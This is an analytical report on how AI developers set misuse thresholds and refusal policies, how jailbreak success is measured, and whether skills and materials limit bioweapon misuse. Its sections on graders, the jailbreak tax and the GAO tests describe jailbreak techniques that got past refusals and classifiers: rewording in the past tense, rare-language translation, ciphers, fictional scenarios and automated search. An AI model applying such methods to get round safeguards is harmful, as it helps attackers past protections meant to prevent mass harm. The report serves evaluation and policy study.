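In February Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "potentially" met its threshold for known weapons, which is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. By August the company was acting as though the models had crossed that threshold, according to a report on Webull, an investment platform. Anthropic had already introduced the stronger safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, which limited the practical effect of this change.

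The change to the threshold for novel weapons was more contentious. The threat model behind this threshold is that better-resourced groups, including teams with expert backing, might create something far more damaging than COVID-19. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" such groups, while The Next Web reported that the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic thinks its models may already significantly help these groups but do not meet the new threshold.

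thezvi worries that the new wording considers only one path to disaster. The change also looks like an attempt to avoid crossing the old threshold, although Anthropic had objected to the old wording before August. Anterola and colleagues quote its April assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic conceded that "many models already" gave significant help if the threshold was read literally. It added that a literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the text. The old threshold may well have been badly worded, but a developer that rewrites a threshold once its models arguably meet it makes the threshold less useful as a commitment.

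In the August report, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic also estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced actor attempts a novel weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that a successful weapon gets used, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates that thezvi mentions, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would fit if there were about ten such actors.

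thezvi considers several of these figures too low, especially the chance of an attempt by a large state that expects to succeed. He also points out that 1 in 50 per decade would be alarming enough. The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 400, so the numbers help mostly by making it clear which assumptions people disagree about.

### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the model to severe harm, tests must be able to measure the relevant ability, the harm must be severe, existing tools must not already make it possible in the same way, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The fourth criterion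 is close to the critics' standard because it excludes a model that only provides what an attacker could already use.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework emphasizes the outcome more. The table below paraphrases the developers' wording, as given by Anterola and colleagues, and adds Anthropic's August revision.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds | AI can substitute for scarce expertise in making novel weapons |
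| OpenAI | Meaningful help with known threats for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | An expert could create a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could do the technical work alone |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help for low- to medium-resourced actors to add severe expected harm | None published |

The lower thresholds are roughly the same, but developers can reach different conclusions about whether a model has crossed them. In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having crossed its lower threshold without definite evidence that it had. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not crossed the company's lower threshold. The models and tests differed, so the two decisions don't show that either company was wrong.

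*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, points out that OpenAI's wording also doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the formula for added harm, that would be the difference between a negligible change in the chance of success and an enormous one.

If another company's chatbot gives the same help, a jailbreak of OpenAI's model adds nothing to what the attacker can do. The help still counts towards OpenAI's threshold, because the comparison is with 2021. This seems sensible, because otherwise every developer could excuse weak safeguards by pointing to the others. Anthropic instead assesses both how much its models add to the risk from other developers' models and what the risk would be if the whole industry behaved as it does.

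OpenAI, like Anthropic, gives nuclear and radiological weapons less attention in its threat models. Its *Preparedness Framework* treats them as a research topic rather than tracking them closely. But its *Frontier Governance Framework* puts them in the same category of systemic risk as chemical and biological weapons, so the company's policies still cover them.

Companies sometimes adopt strong safeguards without a formal threshold that requires them, as Anthropic has for hacking. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts and triggered extra safeguards under OpenAI's policy. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but it triggered no extra safeguards under Anthropic's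 policy. Anthropic still delayed the wide release of Mythos Preview, and its Fable models have classifiers for offensive hacking. OpenAI has since announced that it could not rule out that its technology had reached the higher of its two thresholds for hacking.

### Everyday refusals

Most refusals concern harms unrelated to pandemics, such as writing threats, helping with fraud or giving out someone's private details. Anthropic leaves such harms to its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may not do with its models, and to other research. OpenAI likewise notes that its safeguards cover many harms below the level of its *Preparedness Framework*. Developers also write model specifications, which describe how a model should behave. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI trained reasoning models that learned to apply the company's written safety policy.

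These documents usually take the place of a published threat model. A rule against helping with fraud states what the model should refuse, but not which fraudsters it would stop, what they would do instead, or how much less money they would steal. The rule may still be good, but nobody can examine its assumptions about skills and materials if the developer hasn't stated them.

Small harms can also add up to more than rare large ones. Anterola and colleagues made an illustrative estimate that public access to an advanced model could add $68 billion a year to the cost of cyberattacks. About 73% of that came from phishing, fraudulent business emails and ordinary malicious software. The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves and ignored AI's help to defenders, so the total is very uncertain. If the proportions are even roughly right, everyday refusals deserve the kind of analysis that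 developers now apply only to catastrophic risks.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to address risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 100 people would exceed that threshold but fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### An answer as a policy

A model receives a message without observing who sent it, so it tends to respond to similar messages in similar ways, whoever sends them. The developer therefore has to choose a policy for everyone who might send a given message, including people who will never misuse the answer.

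On this reasoning, the model should refuse when

q × (P₁ − P₀) × D > B,

where q is the share of senders who would use the answer in an attack, and B is the average value of the answer to everyone else. (When q is small, the share of honest senders is close enough to 1 to ignore.) Suppose one sender in a million is planning the catastrophic attack from the earlier example, and the answer would raise the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected harm is 0.000001 × 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10,000 per message. Few answers are worth that much to the average honest sender, so the model should refuse nearly a million people because of one.

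Now suppose that one sender in ten is a scammer who wants help with the wording of an email. If the answer raises the scammer's chance of stealing $2,000 by one percentage point, the expected harm is $2 per message. The model should probably help, even though a much larger share of the senders are dishonest. Neither the senders' bad intentions nor the innocence of the person asking is enough to decide whether the model should answer.

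This also explains why saying "I'm a doctor" may not change the answer much. Attackers can say it too, and some jailbreaks pose as graduate research. Vetting, however, changes who is in the group, so Anthropic's exemptions for approved biology users amount to a separate policy for a group with a much smaller q.

Nobody knows q or the change in the chance of success precisely, and D can be as large as anyone imagines, so a developer could justify refusing almost any biology question by assuming that it might contribute to a pandemic. OpenAI's first and fourth criteria partly protect against this, because they require an identifiable route to the harm and a result that existing tools don't already allow. If an attacker can get an equally good answer elsewhere, the change in the chance of success is zero, so the product is zero even if D is trillions of dollars.

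### The argument against refusals

The critics introduced at the start of the report were writing about risk assessment and not about refusals. Applied to refusals, their case becomes an argument like this:

1. The topic of a request triggers a refusal, whether or not the answer would help anyone cause harm.
2. The information that models refuse to give is already public.
3. Skills and materials, not information, are the real obstacles to serious harm.
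4. Refusing therefore prevents little harm.
5. Refusing also costs legitimate users a great deal.

The conclusion is that developers should refuse much less. The fourth step is inferred from the second and third, but they don't support it sufficiently. A model might provide more than public information by organising it, correcting mistakes or coaching someone through the practical work. The inference also assumes that a small change in the chance of success means a small amount of harm, which doesn't follow when the damage is very large.

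The third premise is also in dispute. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. The critics are right, however, that many tests focus on information. Anterola and colleagues find that most evaluations of biological risk cover the early stages, and that there are no agreed tests for the later practical stages, where the consequences could be greatest. This is a flaw in the tests more than in the threat models, which do mention skills and materials.

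### Does the topic trigger the refusal?

Models often treat two requests on the same subject differently, so topic alone doesn't decide whether they refuse. GPT-4o refused nearly all of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's direct requests but answered most of them when they were reworded in the past tense. Claude v1.3's refusal of a harmless role-play request also suggests that the form of a request can matter more than its subject.

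These results contradict the first premise as a general claim, but they do little to justify refusals. The critics' complaint is that refusals don't correspond to how much an answer would help someone do harm, and a model that reacts to tense or role play has the same fault. Golchin and Wetter's finding that common safety tests rely on alarming words supports a similar complaint, because a developer could do well on such tests by training a model to react to vocabulary.

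The premise fits safety classifiers for biology much better. When Anthropic introduced its stronger protections in 2025, it described them as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks related to weapons development. By February 2026 it called its refusal lines "quite broad when it comes to the relevant topics". Its Fable classifiers flag much dual-use biology. Topic clearly plays a large part, though thezvi exaggerates in complaining of "draconian classifiers on everything biological". However, The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a public model this year.

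Anthropic draws the lines broadly partly because an attacker could ask a series of apparently harmless questions and combine the answers, which is one of the threats in its February report. A classifier that blocked only explicit questions about weapons would miss this attacker, so Anthropic designed its classifiers to limit the tactic. A question's topic is only a rough guide to the asker's intent and to how useful the answer would be, but it is harder to disguise than either, at least if the attacker needs a detailed answer.

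Even in biology, whether a user gets an answer depends on more than the topic. A vetted researcher can get an answer that an ordinary user can't. If the Fable classifiers flag an ordinary user's question, the less capable Opus 5 may still answer it. In that case, Anthropic is withholding only its most capable model's help, which makes sense if the danger lies in expert assistance rather than in facts.

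A better test of the first premise would have specialists judge, for a large sample of blocked requests, how much each answer would have helped an attacker beyond what the attacker could already find. If most of the answers would have helped very little, the critics would be right that the classifier blocks requests mainly because of their topic. The policy might still be worth having if the few dangerous answers were dangerous enough and the classifier could not pick them out more precisely.

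## What a successful jailbreak gives an attacker

How much a refusal prevents depends on what the attacker would have gained from the answer, and most reports of jailbreaks don't measure that. "The jailbreak worked" can mean that the model did not refuse, that its answer was correct and specific, or that the answer gave the attacker more than a search engine would have. Suppose a customer tricks a restaurant's chatbot into answering a question about the recipe for its house sauce. The chatbot might invent a recipe, reveal the real one when it is still secret, or repeat the real one when a local newspaper published it years ago.

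The same attack can have very different success rates, depending on which of these meanings a researcher uses. Suppose a jailbreak prevents a refusal on 90 of 100 requests, 40 of the answers are correct and specific enough to use, and 5 of those 40 contain something the attacker could not easily have found elsewhere. The attack success rate is then 90%, 40% or 5%.

### How graders count a success

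Researchers usually have too many answers to read by hand, so they use automated graders. The crudest kind searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that such graders make jailbreaks look far more effective than they are. For example, when they tried to reproduce the success that Yong and colleagues had reported with Scots Gaelic, they read the full answers and found them mostly vacuous or incoherent.

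Scots Gaelic is therefore a weaker example of mismatched generalisation than it first appeared. GPT-4's safety training evidently didn't cover the language, but the model may not have handled it well enough to be much use.

Souly and colleagues built a grader of their own, StrongREJECT, in which a language model judges whether an answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

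score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets (0.5 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal gets zero, and so does a rambling answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

They then hired five people to rate 1,361 answers and compared each grader's scores with the median human rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the search for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. The phrase search's ranking of jailbreak methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the methods it rated highest tended to be ones that people rated low. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.85.

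A convincing answer can still be wrong, and a human or automated grader that doesn't know the subject may give it full marks. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that even human graders need a lot of expertise to tell whether a harmful answer is any good. StrongREJECT is therefore better at weeding out empty answers than at checking whether the rest are correct.

Graders still disagreed badly in 2026. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and graded the results in three ways. The last column of the table uses StrongREJECT's instructions with a different language model as the judge.

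| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first among the eight attacks on two of these measures and last on the third. For one of the models, Nguyen and colleagues read the translation answers selected by the classifier's selection step and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. These were small models, so the 2.7% doesn't show that translation is useless against a model that writes good Zulu.

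The classifier passed far more of the translations than the grader using StrongREJECT's instructions did, but none of the fictional scenarios, so neither was consistently stricter. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim to know how often each grader was wrong, which would require a set of answers labelled by experts.

Repeated attempts give a grader more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a successful jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without changing it, the attack success rate was 100% by the phrase search and 50% by StrongREJECT's instructions. Some of those successes are probably real, since resampling gets past shallow alignment. But a grader that makes this mistake on 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of making it at least once in 100 such answers, if its errors are independent.

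### Obvious cue words in test sets

Test sets can also make models look safer than they are. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter examined two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found that many of the requests contain cue words real attackers would avoid, such as "steal" or "without getting caught". Both sets also contain near-duplicates. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly identical to another request in the set, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse its near-copies too, and each refusal raises its safety score.

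Golchin and Wetter compared the original requests with versions that kept the harmful aim and the details but dropped the cue words.

| Test set | Original requests | Without cue words |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

These are average attack success rates, and the models included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. An answer had to be both unsafe and practical to count as a success, a much stricter test than whether the model refused. A language model judged the answers, including whether an answer to the reworded request would still serve the original purpose. If it accepted too many that would not, the true increase is smaller, but it would have to be wrong about most of the answers to explain the whole difference.

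A lenient grader overstates what an attack achieves, while a test set full of alarming words overstates how well a model resists. We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### The jailbreak tax

Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbroken answers were poor because the jailbreaks made the models less capable. They tried 37 jailbreaks on a model with no safety training and on GPT-4o with ordinary exam questions. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to cause the largest drops.

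Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax. To measure it they needed questions with known answers that a model would nevertheless refuse, so they taught Llama models to refuse harmless ones. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and 1,000 school maths problems, plus some harder competition maths. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers. The tax is

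(A₀ − A₁) / A₀,

where A₀ is the original model's accuracy and A₁ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Leaving out the refusals keeps the quality of the answers separate from how often the attack works.

The tax varied widely between attacks. On the school maths problems, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 94% to roughly 8%, a tax of 91%. Filling the prompt with examples of a model complying barely reduced accuracy, and nor did retraining the model. Attacks that prevented refusals equally often could have very different taxes, so an attack's success rate doesn't indicate how good the answers are.

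To test jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which its developer had already trained to refuse harmful requests, Nikolić and colleagues reworded the maths problems to mention things like bombs. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with problems about unicorns and magic potions, so strange subject matter alone can't explain the fall.

The rewriting attack did badly here but was one of the most effective in Souly and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that a maths problem has a single right answer, which a careless rewrite can easily change, while an open-ended question about fraud has many useful answers. Another is that StrongREJECT gives high scores to answers that sound right. Both could be true. How much accuracy matters to an attacker depends on the task, since a scam email only has to be convincing while a technical procedure has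 to be correct.

### Smaller losses on stronger models

Anthropic's own limited tests had found similar losses, which offered some reassurance in February 2026, but a larger study by four of the company's researchers weakened that reassurance three months later. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the models on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length.

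An attacker cares more about the quality of the answer than about how much ability the model lost to the jailbreak. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets of questions. A jailbreak that weakens a model may still give the attacker better help than any model would have given a year earlier.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks disguised the request in a cipher. Stronger models are better at reading ciphers, just as GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at reading Base64.

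Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Differences between the attacks may explain the disagreement. In the most damaging attacks Nikolić and colleagues tested, a language model rewrote the question, whereas Zhu and colleagues used only fixed templates and encodings. A stronger model can decode a cipher, but it can't recover a detail that the rewriting removed.

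The loss persists in some cases. Averaged over the five models, it was 12.0% on the questions that depended most on recall and 21.8% on those that needed the most reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, in which the model carries out a job instead of answering a question, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40%.

Even a small loss of accuracy can add up over a long project. Suppose an attacker needs 20 correct answers, can't tell when one is wrong, and starts with a model that is right 95% of the time. Without a jailbreak, the chance of getting all 20 right is 36%. A loss of 7.7% per answer cuts that to 7%, and a loss of 33.1% cuts it to about 0.01%. An expert who notices mistakes and asks again would lose much less, so the jailbreak tax would mainly protect against novices, who would also benefit most from an AI model's help.

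But the strongest attack barely reduced accuracy. Zhu and colleagues attacked Anthropic's classifiers with the automated search that Davies and colleagues had developed. On the three models that the classifiers protect, 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests got through, and Opus 4.6 lost 2% of its accuracy on the harmless questions. Versions of the attack that evaded the classifier better did not produce worse answers.

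Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release should not count on jailbreaks to degrade it. That seems right, although their evidence comes from one company's models and from harmless questions used as substitutes for harmful ones. Most of the other jailbreaks also failed to get past the current classifiers, so their small effect on accuracy would be of little use to an attacker.

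### Is the information public anyway?

A correct and specific answer may still add nothing to what a search engine provides. StrongREJECT is an extreme case because Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, partly so that publishing the answers would do no harm. A jailbreak that scores perfectly on them therefore saves the attacker at most about an hour per question. It might help much more on harder questions, but the score doesn't measure that.

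The critics' second premise, that the information that models refuse to give is already public, is true of those questions by design. Whether it holds more widely depends on what "public" means. The owner might have named each ingredient of the house sauce in a different interview over 20 years. The recipe would then be public in that no part of it is secret, but the rival cook would still have to find the interviews, throw out the mistakes and work out how the pieces fit together.

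The best public evidence on this comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Investigators used common techniques to get around the safeguards and obtained a feasible attack plan from every platform in under 12 hours. Two plans were for mass-casualty bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO concluded that the information was not new, but that the platforms had assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

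In every test, the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but none of this stopped the investigators. Their success is consistent with the strong results that some of the same companies' models achieved on FAR.AI's leaderboard in July, because an investigator who adapts to each refusal and needs only one plan has an easier job than someone looking for a fixed prompt that works on 75% of requests.

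GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the experts included the commander of a big-city bomb squad. These checks are much better evidence than an automated grader's opinion, and they directly address whether the answers were correct. But GAO built no device and carried out no attack, so "viable" is a judgement about the plans.

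The evidence on time saved is weaker. ABC News reports that the investigators tested each platform once, on a randomly assigned scenario. Measuring the time saved would require a second group to plan the same attacks with only a search engine. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and an ordinary attacker may be less practised than its investigators. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

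A jailbreak that saves an attacker time can matter even if all the information it gives is already public. Suppose 100 people start planning an attack, and each week 10% of those remaining give up or get caught. If planning takes eight weeks, about 43 finish. If a jailbreak cuts that to a day, about 98 do. More than twice as many people then have a complete plan, though they may not be able to carry it out.

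The premise is therefore true in a narrow sense, but it doesn't show that refusals achieve nothing. It holds best for a single fact that anyone could look up, and much less well when the attacker needs someone to choose among many facts, put them in order and answer follow-up questions, which chatbots do well.

Companies also defend their models by disputing how useful the answers are. After The New York Times reported on chatbot transcripts in April 2026, the companies replied that the transcripts enabled no real-world harm. A transcript can show that a model answered without showing that the answer would enable harm, but the companies' word isn't enough to establish that it wouldn't. Press reports in July 2026 covered ChatGPT users' queries about weapons. Those queries are evidence of what the users wanted to know, but not of how much the answers would have helped them.

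### Judging a published jailbreak

A jailbroken model's answer to a dangerous question may not help an attacker, though people often treat the absence of a refusal as proof of danger. The House Homeland Security Committee and a research centre of the Department of Homeland Security held a closed briefing at which members of Congress could try jailbroken models. Afterwards Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman, gave Politico the example of asking how to make a nuclear bomb, and said that models without safeguards "gave answers to all of those things". His remark is good evidence that the safeguards were gone, but not that the answers would have helped anyone build a bomb, since a model could answer that question by repeating an encyclopedia article.

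A jailbreak may be dangerous even if the published answer is vague or easy to find, because responsible researchers don't publish answers that would help an attacker. GAO removed specific results from its public report, and Souly and colleagues avoided questions with dangerous answers. Published examples are therefore likely to be less harmful than the worst that the same method could produce.

A published jailbreak shows that a particular model, with the safeguards running at the time, failed to block a particular request. If the method is universal, it probably works on more serious requests too. To find out how dangerous that is, specialists would have to try the jailbreak on requests whose answers they could never publish, and compare the results with what they could find in the same time without it.

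## Skills and materials as barriers to misuse

The critics' third premise is that most attackers who got a correct answer from a jailbroken model would still fail when they tried to use it, because they lack the skills or can't get the materials. The evidence comes mainly from biology, where researchers have studied weapons programmes that struggled despite having money, staff and detailed instructions.

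### What instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge comes in several kinds, and AI is unlikely to affect them all equally. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, use a classification that Revill and Jefferson adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, such as the fact that a restaurant's sauce needs a wide pan. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body learns through practice, such as how hard to whisk. Collective tacit knowledge is spread across a team with different expertise, and no member has all of it. If the kitchen staff leave for different restaurants, none of them could make the sauce alone.

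A language model could plausibly supply a good deal of the weak kind. It can describe the somatic kind, but a description isn't practice.

Beginners can need a lot of practice even in ordinary, harmless biology. Members of a community laboratory in Manchester found that the hardest part of a routine technique was handling tiny amounts of liquid, which the more experienced members said had taken them weeks to learn. A student in iGEM, an international competition in engineering living things, gave up on laboratory work after a few weeks because there wasn't enough time to learn the basics. iGEM teams typically have senior academics to guide them. These are only anecdotes, but they involve people who had good instructions and didn't need to work in secret.

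Professionals run into the same problem. Kathleen Vogel interviewed the scientists who made a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, an experiment that many people took as a sign that terrorists could soon do the same. According to Jefferson and her co-authors, Vogel found that one of the most difficult steps depended on craft-like techniques, and that the published protocols didn't indicate how difficult it was.

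### Programmes that had the instructions

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet anthrax weapon, designed at an institute in Russia and meant to be produced at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The Stepnogorsk plant received extensive protocols and samples, but its staff could not make the weapon until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Even then, adapting the process to the local equipment, expertise and conditions took three more years of experiments. The plant took five years to achieve production, and the result differed from the original design. Producing the Soviet smallpox weapon also required in-person help from its designers.

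She expects most covert programmes to do worse. They usually start with little relevant expertise, and secrecy makes it harder for their members to learn from one another. The threat of an inspection or a police inquiry can make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy its records.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known failure outside a state. According to Olvera, it had an estimated $1 billion, along with doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. The cult had made several separate mistakes, so correcting any one of them would not have been enough, and its specialists had no experience with the particular steps that went wrong. (Aum did kill people with a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway in 1995.)

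People disagree about how far to generalise from Aum. A reader who had worked with DNA replied to Olvera that the cult was a case of "freakish incompetence" that might not recur. The reader also said that basic laboratory technique is enough for most of the tasks she describes, and pointed to a more methodical and relatively successful attack by the Rajneeshee group in 1984.

Stepnogorsk also shows that the need for tacit knowledge does not make such weapons impossible, since the plant eventually succeeded. The missing knowledge only delayed the plant by several years, because the state could send experts to help. Aum had no such experts to call on. For AI, the important question is whether a model can do what the visiting team did.

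In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues found almost no evidence on whether getting information from a language model leads to success at any later step towards an attack. They knew of no empirical study that connected the two. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world had the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti's later model starts from about 89,000 people who could do the technical work, so estimates of the group's size differ by a factor of about three.

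Because of this gap, they want risk assessments to cover the whole chain of steps, which still seems right to me. Their conclusion that popular fears lacked scientific support was about the models of 2024, so it applies less well today. Their suggestion that assessors concentrate on specialised biological models rather than general-purpose ones is also weaker now, given what Anthropic says Fable 5 can do in biology.

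### Brent and McKelvey's reply

Brent and McKelvey, writing for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, think it is a mistake to rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse, because knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about their paper, describes how they break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could give useful guidance on each. On this view, most of the supposed barrier consists of things that could have been explained but hadn't been.

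Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training or mentor and relied heavily on what he could find online. He still managed to choose between alternatives, work around practical constraints and deal with unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey say his work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

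*Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* also reports that three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) all gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task. It concludes that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. The paper's first version, from June 2025, warned that it might already be too late for better tests to help.

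The Breivik case is weaker support than it looks. Breivik was doing chemistry, and Olvera points out that a trace of contamination usually does little harm there. In biology, the contaminant can grow until it ruins the work. A single success also doesn't show how many people tried something similar and gave up.

Breivik succeeded before chatbots existed. If a determined amateur could teach himself from the internet, tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier than the critics believe, but AI would also have had less to add in his case. AI could still help people who are less persistent than Breivik, or save them time.

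The conversations with the three models are more relevant, but they show only that a model can state the guidance, not that a beginner could follow it.

### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "tacit". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can make some tacit knowledge explicit when they work side by side, but she disputes that all tacit knowledge is of this kind. Some skills are unconscious, so an expert may not know which of their own habits make an experiment work, and other knowledge exists only in a team or in the way an organisation runs. Brent and McKelvey could accept all this and still argue that an attacker doesn't need much of this knowledge.

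The two sides disagree more about beginners. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people without some initial skill can't tell good AI advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions don't give them laboratory skills or the expertise to adapt the instructions to local conditions. An expert can judge the advice better, but must still check it in the lab. Brent and McKelvey put more weight on persistence. They think someone who keeps describing what went wrong and getting sensible suggestions can make up for a lack of training.

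Unlike the protocols sent to Stepnogorsk, a model can answer questions, which makes it more like the visiting team than like a manual. But the visitors could also see what the staff were doing, including mistakes the staff hadn't noticed and so wouldn't have asked about. Olvera mentions that AI systems can now give feedback on laboratory work from live video, which would narrow this difference.

The two sides also consider different attackers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's strongest examples are state programmes that had to produce and deliver a weapon on a large scale, which required different skills at each stage. Brent and McKelvey are mostly concerned with motivated individuals and small groups. One could consistently think that AI can't keep a large covert programme organised but could help a lone attacker past one technical obstacle.

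Neither past programmes nor conversations with a model can settle whether AI lowers these barriers, because the programmes had no AI and the conversations don't require anyone to do the practical work. Laboratory trials with beginners are a more direct test.

Both sides expect the skill barrier to weaken, but they disagree about how soon. In 2009, the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described synthetic biology as an "assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* found very few other mentions of the subject in writing by policy analysts. Jefferson and her colleagues thought Mukunda and Oye's prediction was too simple. They noted that aircraft makers use standard, well-understood parts, yet most people still can't build an airliner.

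They also noticed that the field's publicity affects how dangerous the field sounds. If engineers are making biology easy for everyone, the risk of misuse rises, but if the work still depends on skills that are hard to learn, both the promise and the danger are smaller. Similarly, an AI company that advertises a model as an expert collaborator for scientists can't consistently assure regulators that the model would be useless to a beginner with bad intentions.

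Olvera reports that some well-funded laboratories already have automated systems that reproduce the fine judgements of experienced staff. Experts must calibrate each system for its task, so a novice could not simply switch one on. But even the most sceptical specialists she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to arrive eventually.

### Materials and the supplier's check

An attacker who needs materials usually has to get them from somebody who can refuse. Many laboratories, for example, order synthetic DNA online from companies that make it. These suppliers can screen orders by checking for sequences linked to dangerous organisms or toxins and by checking who the customer is. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that researchers still regard DNA synthesis as the key point at which to intercept misuse, because it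 turns a digital sequence into physical material.

Obtaining a pathogen's DNA is not enough to make a weapon. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist bought a fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a home address. The purchase exposed poor vetting, but Jefferson and colleagues stress that obtaining such fragments is only the first step in a complicated process that requires specialist expertise and equipment.

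Screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary for most of its history. The United States began making it a condition of federal research funding in 2024, and on 5 November 2026 the White House replaced those rules with a stricter policy. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) summarises the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by the standards agency NIST, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block jobs that the software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years,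 and the violation can count against the whole institution.

| Jurisdiction | Legal position in 2026 | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding and their suppliers |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA, if it passes |
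| United Kingdom | Guidance published in 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over other provisions | Nobody yet |

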